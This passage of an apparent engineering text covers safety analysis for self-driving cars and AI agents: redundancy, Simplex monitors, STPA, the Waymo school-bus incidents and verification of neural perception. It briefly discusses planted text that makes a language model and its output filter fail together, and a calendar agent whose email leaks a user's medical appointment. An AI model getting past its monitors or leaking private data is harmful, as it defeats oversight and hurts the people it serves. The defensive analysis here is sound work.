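Most self-driving developers combine data from cameras, radar and lidar into one picture of the surroundings. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, considers sensors used this way complementary but not truly redundant, since the car has nothing to fall back on if that picture is wrong. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes a design with two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar. Each channel builds its own picture and can drive a car alone, and the company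 has run a separate test fleet for each. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

Mobileye then multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing a critical object to get the probability that the whole system misses it, and so sets each channel a much less demanding target in validation. The company expects this to reduce the data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands. But the reduction depends on the channels failing independently, and testing each channel separately cannot reveal whether they miss the same objects. Neither of these accounts includes a measured rate of joint misses.

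Fog can make a camera and a lidar fail together, because it obscures the camera's view and scatters the lidar's laser pulses. Suppose, with invented figures, that each channel misses 1 object in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in fog, and that 1% of encounters happen in fog. Each channel's average miss rate is then about 1 in 5,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss once in 25 million encounters. The true figure is about once in a million, even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather. Radar works better in fog, which is a good reason to use it in the second channel.

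Training can also cause the channels to fail together. If neither channel's training data includes an overturned lorry, both may fail to recognise one. Engineers sometimes have annotators label objects in camera images, then use software to copy the labels to the matching lidar data. Both networks then learn to ignore objects like the ones the annotators missed. Mobileye's channels also use the same rules for safe distances, so a badly chosen parameter in those rules would affect both.

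The case for independence is still better for a camera paired with lidar or radar than for two language models. Darkness makes many objects hard for a camera to detect but hardly affects lidar, while lettering on a sign is easy for a camera to read but nearly invisible to radar. In Littlewood and Miller's extension of the formula, the covariance should therefore be much smaller for such a pair than for two camera networks, though measuring it would require joint data from both sensors.

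### When the channels disagree

A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two channels, so the car needs an arbiter. If the arbiter brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, the car misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Two channels that each report a phantom obstacle once in 100 hours would make the car brake unnecessarily about once every 50 hours. If the arbiter brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but the car misses any obstacle that either channel misses.

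Some older systems could switch to a safe state when their two programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which disconnected if its two programs differed by too much for too long. Disconnecting was safe because the crew could land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A car at motorway speed has no equally safe state, because stopping in its lane risks a collision from behind. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking before the Tempe crash partly because there was no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

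A better arbiter would adjust for conditions, giving more weight to lidar at night and to radar in fog. But this makes the arbiter more complex, and both channels depend on that single component.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A backup can be less capable than the component it protects. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches between it and a simple, trusted controller.

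The decision module doesn't need to judge whether the complex controller's command is a good one. It only checks whether, after carrying out the command, the system would still be in a state from which the trusted controller could keep it safe. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped van at 15 m/s, and the trusted controller can brake at 6 m/s². It then needs

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres

to stop. The decision module runs ten times a second, and the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. If the complex planner wants to hold its speed when the van is 25 metres away, the module allows it, because 23.5 metres will remain at the next check. At 20 metres only 18.5 would remain, so the trusted controller takes over immediately. A real system would add allowances for brake delay and measurement error.

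Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives its main point as the need for a simple and reliable core, which matters more than the degree of diversity. Engineers can verify a short braking routine far more thoroughly than a neural network. A later variant, *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), uses checks during operation to do without a baseline controller verified in advance. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.)

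In the example, though, the distance to the van comes from perception. If both controllers use the same list of objects and the van is missing from it, the decision module approves every command until the crash. In Tempe, a trusted controller that relied on Uber's predicted paths would have inherited their error. Simplex protects against bad planning, but it protects against bad perception only if the monitor has its own source of information. The trusted action must also be safe in the circumstances, and hard braking may be unsafe with a lorry close behind.

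### When a filter counts as an independent barrier

A filter that screens a language model's output plays a similar role to the decision module. Its value depends on how often it misses the bad outputs that this model produces, which can differ greatly from its miss rate on a standard test set. Suppose the shop's assistant proposes an improper refund in 1 of every 100 conversations, and the filter missed 5% of such cases in testing. Multiplying the two rates gives one improper refund getting past the filter per 2,000 conversations. But if a fifth of the improper refunds come from planted text that makes both the assistant and the filter fail, and the filter misses 5% of the rest, the rate is about 1 in 420.

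Buying the filter from another company is weak evidence that it will fail independently of the other components. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. A learned filter is also vulnerable to attacks that transfer from one model to another.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much a different model family helps when two models check the same claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

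*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36. Both models then accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this joint rate to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate to 10% and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 6.3%. Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues fit this pattern. They used two methods to read the judgements of 15 open models from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under the other. These models judged fixed statements, so a filter that reads another model's fluent justification for a refund might do worse.

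Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A developer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for instance that a purchase was more than 30 days ago and that it was not. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

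Ordinary software can be a stronger barrier where a developer can state the rule exactly. If code looks up the purchase date and blocks any refund after 30 days, planted text cannot change the result. But the code and the model can still fail together for other reasons. If someone enters a purchase date that is too recent in the order database, both will approve a refund that they should refuse. A developer therefore has to check, for each possible cause of a bad output, whether the filter would still work.

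## Finding hazards in the interactions

Before a developer can check whether a filter still works under each cause of a bad output, someone has to list the causes. Safety engineers call this hazard analysis, and they try to do it before anyone gets hurt. They have several methods, and the hazards they find depend a good deal on where the method starts.

### Three ways into the same problem

A driverless car approaches a school bus that has stopped to load children. The bus's red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the bus shows these signals.

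In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst starts from the parts and asks how each could fail and what would follow. For example, a camera could freeze on an image from before the stop arm came out, and the driving software might then treat the bus as parked and drive past. Many analysts rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. This can rank a minor failure above a dangerous one. A frozen camera rated 10, 2 and 3 scores 60, while a rattling cabin fan rated 3, 6 and 5 scores 90. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations published a joint handbook that replaced the product with a table giving severity the most weight.

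*Fault tree analysis* starts from the accident and works backwards. The analyst writes "car passes a loading school bus" at the top and asks which combinations of events would bring it about, joining them with "and" and "or". Suppose there are two routes. Either the software is confidently wrong about the signals, which happens with 0.05% of buses, or it is unsure, asks a remote worker and gets a wrong answer. If it is unsure about 2% of buses and the worker gets 1% of those wrong, then

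P(car passes) = 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0007,

or about one bus in 1,400. The 1% has to come from the buses that confuse the software, which may well be harder for people too. A fault tree handles combinations better than FMEA and produces a probability. But it contains only the routes that the analyst thought of.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents without failures, starts from control actions, the commands that one part of a system gives another. The analyst asks in which contexts each command would be unsafe. For example, a self-driving car that has stopped for a school bus should issue the command "move off" only after the bus has folded in its stop arm. Issuing it a few seconds earlier would be dangerous, and the car could do so even if no component had failed.

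STPA overlaps with fault tree analysis and failure mode analysis. An analyst can include a bad decision in a fault tree or list a person's wrong answer as a failure mode, but STPA prompts the analyst to look for such cases every time.

### Faults and inadequate designs

Carmakers divide these hazards between two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. The cause may be a random hardware fault, such as a failing memory chip, or a systematic one, such as a programming mistake that makes the code depart from its requirements. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in the relevant situation, and by how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how strict the development process has to be. The avoidability rating is much less meaningful when the car has no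 driver.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. These can come from a gap in the specification, or from a sensor or algorithm that performs as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. Uber's prediction software, which had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block, would fall under ISO 21448. A malfunction such as a cracked lidar falls under ISO 26262 instead.

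Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 shows how a change in one part of a system can make the design of another part inadequate. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not make cars drive past a school bus's stop arm until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car that had stopped for a loading school bus sometimes determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove past the stop arm to clear the way.

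This is close to a pure interaction failure. Making way for buses is sensible, and Waymo presumably changed the prediction method to improve predictions. An FMEA of the prediction software could have listed "wrongly expects the bus to move", but to find the hazard, the analyst would have had to trace that error into a feature written earlier for another purpose. Which standard covers the defect depends on Waymo's requirements, which the company has not published. It was a systematic fault under ISO 26262 if they already ranked staying stopped for a school bus above making way for it, or a gap in the specification under ISO 21448 if they left the ranking open.

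The first event that Waymo traced to the defect was on 22 September 2025. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles. With the new software, the vehicles no longer prioritise making way over staying stopped for an active school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour. But Michigan Public (2025) quotes an Austin school district letter about a Waymo car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

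The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

### Austin, 12 January 2026

Eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed another Austin school bus. The facts below come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which the agency labels preliminary and subject to change.

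At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

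The NTSB has not determined a cause. An analysis that stopped at "human error" would not explain why the agent answered "No" or why one wrong word was enough to move the car.

### Working through the incident with STPA

The analysis in this part is the author's own. It uses the NTSB's preliminary facts, and neither the NTSB nor Waymo has endorsed it.

STPA begins with *losses*, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. Here the main loss is death or injury to a child or another road user. Breaking the law is another, because the operator can lose its permission to drive. Failing to get people where they are going is also a loss, and it is the one that Waymo's feature for making way was meant to prevent. Leaving it out of the analysis would hide the conflict that led to the recall.

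The next step is to identify *hazards*, which are states of the system that can lead to those losses. The obvious one is that the car moves past a school bus while the bus's signals are active. The opposite hazard is that the car stands still for no good reason where it blocks traffic, perhaps an ambulance.

The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. The driving software commands the brakes and motor, and the sensors report on the bus and the road. When the software is unsure, it sends a question to a remote agent, who checks what the car transmits and replies. The bus driver directs surrounding traffic with the lights and stop arms but cannot tell whether the car has recognized these signals. At the level above the car, Waymo writes the software, the agents' instructions and the wording of the prompts, and decides where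 and when the cars run. It learns about mistakes from its own monitoring and from the school district, whose buses carry cameras. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, can press Waymo for a recall but relies largely on reports from others to learn whether it worked.

Each controller in this structure acts on a *process model*, its current picture of the thing it controls. When the car stopped, its process model presumably included a bus that might be loading. After the agent replied, that possibility no longer kept the car stopped.

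Next, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The table shows this for the software's command to move off and the agent's answer that the signals are not active.

| Type of unsafe control action | Software commands the car to move off | Agent answers "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The bus has switched off its signals, but the car stays and blocks the lane | The signals are off, but no answer comes and the car stays |
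| Given when unsafe | The car moves off while the signals are active | The signals are active |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves as soon as the stop arm folds, with a child still in the road | The answer was right when the agent looked, but the signals came on before it arrived |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car starts to pass, then halts beside the bus and hides children from other drivers | Does not apply, since a single answer has no duration |

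In Austin, both controllers gave their commands in an unsafe context. No one has reported the events in the other entries happening, but a designer would have to deal with them too. For instance, a car that waits correctly for the signals and then pulls away at once could still hit a slow child.

### Why the agent might have said "No"

The last step is to find *causal scenarios*, which explain how a controller could give an unsafe command. The published facts do not show which of these scenarios occurred.

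The agent may have been unable to see the signals. A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so a still image or a choppy video can show it as off. A delayed feed could show the bus as it was before the arms came out. The agent may also have been overloaded or rushed, which depends on how remote assistance is staffed.

The wording of the prompt is another candidate. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" may mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, or that it is one with its signals off. "Active signals" is also vague, because a bus has turn signals and hazard lights as well. By the time the agent replied, four drivers had passed the bus, which could easily suggest that passing was allowed.

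Then there is the car's side. How much should one "No" count against what the car's own sensors have picked up? Suppose, with invented figures, that the software puts the chance of active signals at 70% and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, whichever the right answer is. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045,

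or about 1 in 22. That is high when the alternative is to wait until the bus leaves. If the software had started out 99% sure, the same reply would bring the figure down only to about 67%, and the car should plainly stay put. Waymo has not published how confident the software was or how it weighs an agent's answer.

The software can issue the same unsafe command for other reasons. It may recognise the signals correctly but give another goal priority, as in the recalled release. Or it may never treat the bus as a reason to stop. The incident in Georgia that prompted NHTSA's first investigation might have happened this way. As NHTSA described it to Waymo, the car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off and turned left around the front of the bus.

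A team that asks only what went wrong in the last incident will fix one cause of the hazard at a time. Waymo's November fix changed how the software ranks two goals once it has recognised an active school bus. On the facts so far, that change could not have helped on 12 January if the agent's reply had already led the software to treat the signals as inactive.

### From scenarios to requirements

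Each scenario suggests something that the system ought to guarantee. A first draft might read:

- The car stays stopped while its own sensors indicate flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and a single remote "No" cannot override them.
- The prompt asks about one observable fact, such as whether the stop arm is out, and offers "can't tell" as an answer. The car treats "can't tell" as a yes.
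- An answer expires after a second or two, and the car checks the signals and the road again before moving.
- Waymo repeats the analysis whenever a release changes how the car predicts or ranks what other road users will do.
- Waymo keeps its cars away from loading buses for as long as it knows of an unrepaired way in which they pass them.

The first requirement can lead to the hazard of blocking the road, because a broken-down bus with its lights stuck on could hold the car indefinitely. Someone must therefore have the authority to release the car, perhaps two agents who each see the video. However, two people looking at the same dark frame can make the same mistake, which would be a common-cause failure of the kind discussed earlier.

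The last requirement concerns the company rather than the car. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking software to avoid the buses, and that as far as he knows it did neither. An FMEA of the vehicle would probably not have covered these company decisions, although the method doesn't exclude them.

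A list like this is easy to produce after the event. It shows how STPA works, but it is not evidence that an analyst in 2024 would have listed the wording of a prompt as a hazard.

### After the fix

The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, up from 19 before the recall, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

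On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. A query is a round of questions, not a finding (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

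Without the total, we can't tell how much the fix helped. The defective release was in wide use for only about two months, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if they had become much rarer. But NHTSA's statement does show that the behaviour continued after the fix.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that keeps changing, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The lack of citations is encouraging if the claim is complete, but citations are only a partial measure because schools close for the summer and somebody has to record each violation. Koopman observes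 that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on people happening to see a violation.

The NTSB's investigation was still under way in November 2026, according to St-Pierre. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. Investigators may well find that the agent's "No" had a cause not listed above.

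### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and John Thomas say in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that, in the comparisons they know of, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. The results of independent studies are less one-sided.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more of the software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. They rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Testing with students is a fair way to measure how much a method helps beginners, but an engineer with twenty years of FMEA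 experience might get quite different results.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system. Both found hazards of nearly every type. STPA found more hazards caused by software errors and slightly more caused by interactions between components, while FMEA found more caused by component failures. These results contradict the handbook's stronger claim and suggest that STPA's advantage in finding interaction hazards, its main selling point, can be small when careful people use either method. However, the study covered only one system, and counting hazards gives trivial and deadly ones equal weight.

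On this evidence, dropping FMEA in favour of STPA would be a mistake. A driverless car contains thousands of parts that wear out, and working through them one at a time, as FMEA does, is tedious but effective.

One weakness of STPA is that its results depend on the analyst, above all on how the analyst draws the control structure. If the diagram above had ended at the car, the analysis would not have covered prompts, staffing or Waymo's decision to keep operating. Two competent analysts could draw that boundary in different places, and STPA has no test for which is right.

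The method also gives no probabilities. The Austin analysis identifies a stale video feed and a badly worded prompt but doesn't indicate which is more likely, so a company that can fix only one must get that estimate elsewhere. Leveson regards this omission as honest because nobody can measure the probability that a software designer has overlooked something. This is a reasonable point about design errors, but some problems, such as wrong answers from remote agents, happen often enough to count, and refusing to estimate their rate discards information.

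An analyst also cannot prove that an STPA is complete. The four types cover the ways a given command can be unsafe, but the contexts and causal scenarios come from people's imagination and experience, so a table with no empty cells can look more thorough than it is.

### Agents built on language models

STPA carries over to language-model agents fairly naturally, since a tool call is a control action. For example, the shop assistant could call its refund tool when the policy forbids a refund, fail to call it when the customer is owed one, or call it before the order lookup has returned. Each is an unsafe action even if the model, the lookup and the payment software all work.

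*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a published sketch of a safety case, which is an argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the sketch, a language-model agent works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes of hazards that unstructured analysis may miss, and suggested using it alongside existing checks such as model evaluations. Because the deployment is hypothetical, this example is better evidence that STPA can be applied than that it prevents harm.

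In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) also turn the results into rules that ordinary software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, update an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the colleague reveals the reason, even though nobody attacked the system and each tool worked as intended.

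Their version of STPA starts from the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value prompt notice, so a late update is also a loss. These losses lead to two requirements: the agent must leave private details out of emails unless the user has authorised sharing them, and it must tell attendees promptly about every change.

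Nothing guarantees that a language model will follow requirements written in that form, so Doshi and colleagues restate them as constraints on data and on the order of tool calls. All details of an event must be hidden from people who are not attending it, and no email may contain data that must be hidden from its recipient. Every call to the update tool must be followed directly by one email to each attendee. Software outside the model would intercept each tool call and block it, require it, allow it or ask the user to confirm it. The user would be asked to confirm only when something was at stake, which matters because people who face constant confirmation requests soon approve them without reading them.

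To test the idea, they built a formal model of the agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. This is a much stronger result than a high score from a filter, but it applies only to the formal model, as they had not yet built the software that would intercept real tool calls. The guarantee also relies on correct labels. If the calendar tool marks a medical appointment as public, the rule will let it through.

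The rules also need a hazard analysis. One cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention is to block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to discover a clash, so, applied literally, this policy would also block the notices that attendees should receive. The rule requiring an email after every call to the update tool is also hazardous, because a call can fail, and the colleague would then be told of a new time while the calendar still showed the old one. Checking "send email" against STPA's four types of unsafe control action readily reveals this problem, under actions given in an unsafe context, whereas the paper's simplified procedure has no step that would prompt an analyst to look for it.

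Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything. The same limit applies to STPA in general. An analyst can think through the contexts in which a calendar agent might send an email, but for a general-purpose assistant with a web browser and a command line, a single control action like "run this command" covers millions of different acts, and the table of unsafe contexts could grow indefinitely.

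## What tests of the parts show about the whole

A hazard analysis produces requirements, and engineers have to check that the finished system meets them. They cannot test a complete self-driving car in every situation it might meet, so they would like to test the perception software, the planner and the brakes separately and deduce that the car is safe. This deduction is sound under certain conditions, but a neural network that detects pedestrians rarely satisfies them.

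### From contracts to a safety goal

A *contract* states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Computer scientists write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩ to mean that if the inputs of component *M* satisfy the assumption *A*, its outputs satisfy the guarantee *G*. For two components in a row, the assume-guarantee rule is

if ⟨*E*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*D*⟩ and ⟨*E* ∧ *D*⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*S*⟩, then ⟨*E*⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*S*⟩.

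Here *E* describes the environment, *D* is what the first component guarantees to the second, *S* is the safety goal, and ∥ means the two components run together.

Suppose *M*₁ is perception, *M*₂ is the planner with the brakes, and *S* is that the car stops before reaching a stationary obstacle. The environment *E* is a dry, level road on which the car does at most 20 m/s. Perception guarantees to report any obstacle in the lane within 0.3 seconds of its coming within 60 metres. The planner and brakes guarantee to start braking within 0.5 seconds of the report, at 6 m/s² or more. The car then needs at most

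20 × 0.8 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 16 + 33.3 = 49.3 metres,

which is less than 60, so *S* follows. One team can check the detection range with a camera and another can check the brakes on a track, and neither needs the other's equipment.

The conclusion fails if the assumption about the environment is false. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 66 metres to stop, although the brakes still meet their contract, which covers only dry roads. The conclusion also fails if the contracts leave a gap between components. The perception team might measure its 0.3 seconds only up to the first detection, while a tracker takes another 0.6 seconds to confirm the object before passing it on. The car travels 12 metres in those 0.6 seconds, more than its 10.7-metre margin.

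A driving system is also a loop. Hard braking tips the car's nose down and changes what the camera sees, so the perception component's assumptions depend on how the brakes behave, and the brakes' assumptions depend on perception. Engineers can still use the rule, but they have to show that the guarantees up to each moment ensure that the assumptions hold at the next.

### A specification for "pedestrian"

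When *M*₁ is a neural network, the hardest premise to establish is ⟨*E*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*D*⟩. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, note that researchers have no agreed formal definition of correctness for such a component. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^(1,000 × 600 × 3) values, a number with more than four million digits. Specifying the network fully would require a rule for which of those images contain a pedestrian. Nobody can write that rule in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a network instead.

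Developers use labelled examples instead. With these, they can establish that a network agrees with human annotators on, say, 99% of a collection of images. This does not provide the guarantee the rule requires, which must hold for every input satisfying *E*.

Sometimes a narrower contract is possible, such as "report any solid object taller than 30 centimetres in the lane". This avoids the word "pedestrian", and a team can test it with dummies and boxes. It might be enough for emergency braking, but it would not have been enough in the Tempe crash, where the software needed the right label to predict where the woman was going.

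### Searching for the errors that matter

Dreossi and colleagues get around the missing specification by writing one for the whole car, which must keep its distance from the obstacle above zero. They then search for a case that violates this specification, a method called falsification.

Their first test system is a simulated car with emergency braking that approaches a stationary car. Within 30 metres it relies on radar, and beyond that on an image classifier. The researchers simulate every starting speed and distance twice, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If *U*⁺ and *U*⁻ are the sets of starting conditions that are safe in each case, the classifier's errors should matter only in

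*U*⁺ \ *U*⁻,

the conditions that are safe with perfect classification and unsafe without it. For those conditions they generate pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They then run the full simulation on the pictures that the real classifier gets wrong.

AlexNet, an early image network, missed cars in the middle of the road in dim pictures. A miss at 45 metres was harmless at 25 mph but led to a collision at 27 mph. When the researchers moved the car in the 27 mph picture to one side, the network recognised it and the simulated car avoided it. Another network, Inception-v3, missed a car about 5 metres away, but radar had taken over by then, so the miss made no difference.

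In a second experiment, a small network for detecting cows on the road classified 95% of its validation images correctly. However, most of the misclassified images that the search found caused the car to hit the cow.

Falsification can find violations but cannot prove that none remain, and here the search varied pictures in only three ways. A classifier that is always wrong is also not necessarily the worst case. A system could be safe when labels are always right and when they are always wrong, yet unsafe when they alternate, and this search would skip such a case. In Tempe, the label kept changing, and each change erased the pedestrian's history.

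### Replacing the network with its error rates

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses a probabilistic description of the network in place of a guarantee. The network is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera image to estimate how far an aeroplane is from the centre line of a taxiway and which way the aeroplane is pointing. A controller steers the aeroplane using those estimates.

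The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known answers and counted how often it mistook each position or heading for another. The heading results were as follows.

| True heading | Judged straight | Judged left | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then replaced the camera and network with a random draw from the matching row, and added simple models of the controller and the aeroplane. The result is a small Markov chain, a system that moves between a few states with known probabilities. A program called a model checker can calculate the probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state, such as leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees off course.

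The first steps are simple enough to work out by hand (the calculation is the author's, from the published model). The aeroplane starts on the centre line, pointing straight. Mostly because the network misjudges its heading as left, the controller turns it right 26.6% of the time. It is now right of the line and pointing right. If the network again judges the heading as left, and also places the aeroplane on the line, the controller turns it right again and it passes the 35-degree limit. The chance of a second wrong turn is about 3.7%, so the chance of both is

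0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01.

The 1% chance of passing the limit within two steps describes the whole system, although it comes from tests of the network alone. It depends on the assumption by Păsăreanu and colleagues that each image is drawn independently. But perception errors often persist from one image to the next. If the first misjudgement of heading always led to the second, the chance of passing the limit would be about 9%.

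The same assumption affects their safeguard, a check on the network's internal values that flags images it is likely to get wrong. The check passes 82% of images. When it rejects one, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. The safeguard lowered the calculated risk of an error. On a badly lit taxiway, however, rejections could come in a row, and the system would then abort more often than calculated. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions, and so analyses them separately. That removes one shared cause of error, though others will remain within each condition.

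An analyst can also work backwards from the safety of the whole system to requirements on one part. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) assumes that TaxiNet could output anything, then derives the conditions its outputs must meet for the aeroplane to stay safe. These conditions give the network's developers a target even though nobody has specified what a taxiway looks like.

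### Planners that score well on recorded driving

Developers test planners in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, they feed the planner recorded data and score its output against the recording, usually against the path a human driver took. The planner's choices have no effect on the next input. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the plan and the next input depends on where it ends up. (Replaying saved conversations to the shop's assistant is an open-loop test too, since the customer's next message stays the same whatever the assistant replies.)

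When a planner controls a car, its errors accumulate. If it steers 10 centimetres too far left, it starts its next plan 10 centimetres off, in a position that its training data may not cover. An open-loop test doesn't measure this accumulation because each plan starts from the human driver's recorded path.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Scores run from 0 to 100.

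| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars react | Closed-loop, other cars follow the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 92 | 93 |

The first six planners rank in nearly opposite orders in open-loop and closed-loop tests. PDM-Open, the best in open loop, receives no information about other road users. It extrapolates the car's own motion along the middle of the lane, which is usually close to what a human does. In closed loop, however, its errors can carry the car off the road.

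PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's plan and uses a network to adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's steering controller never uses. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but didn't change the driving.

The closed-loop scores also have problems. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), on the nuPlan benchmark, points out that the reacting cars follow a rule much like IDM's, which may favour IDM. The effect seems small, because IDM does just as well among cars that follow the recording. PDM-Closed also chooses between candidate plans with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring, so part of its score of 92 comes from that resemblance.

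### Newer benchmarks

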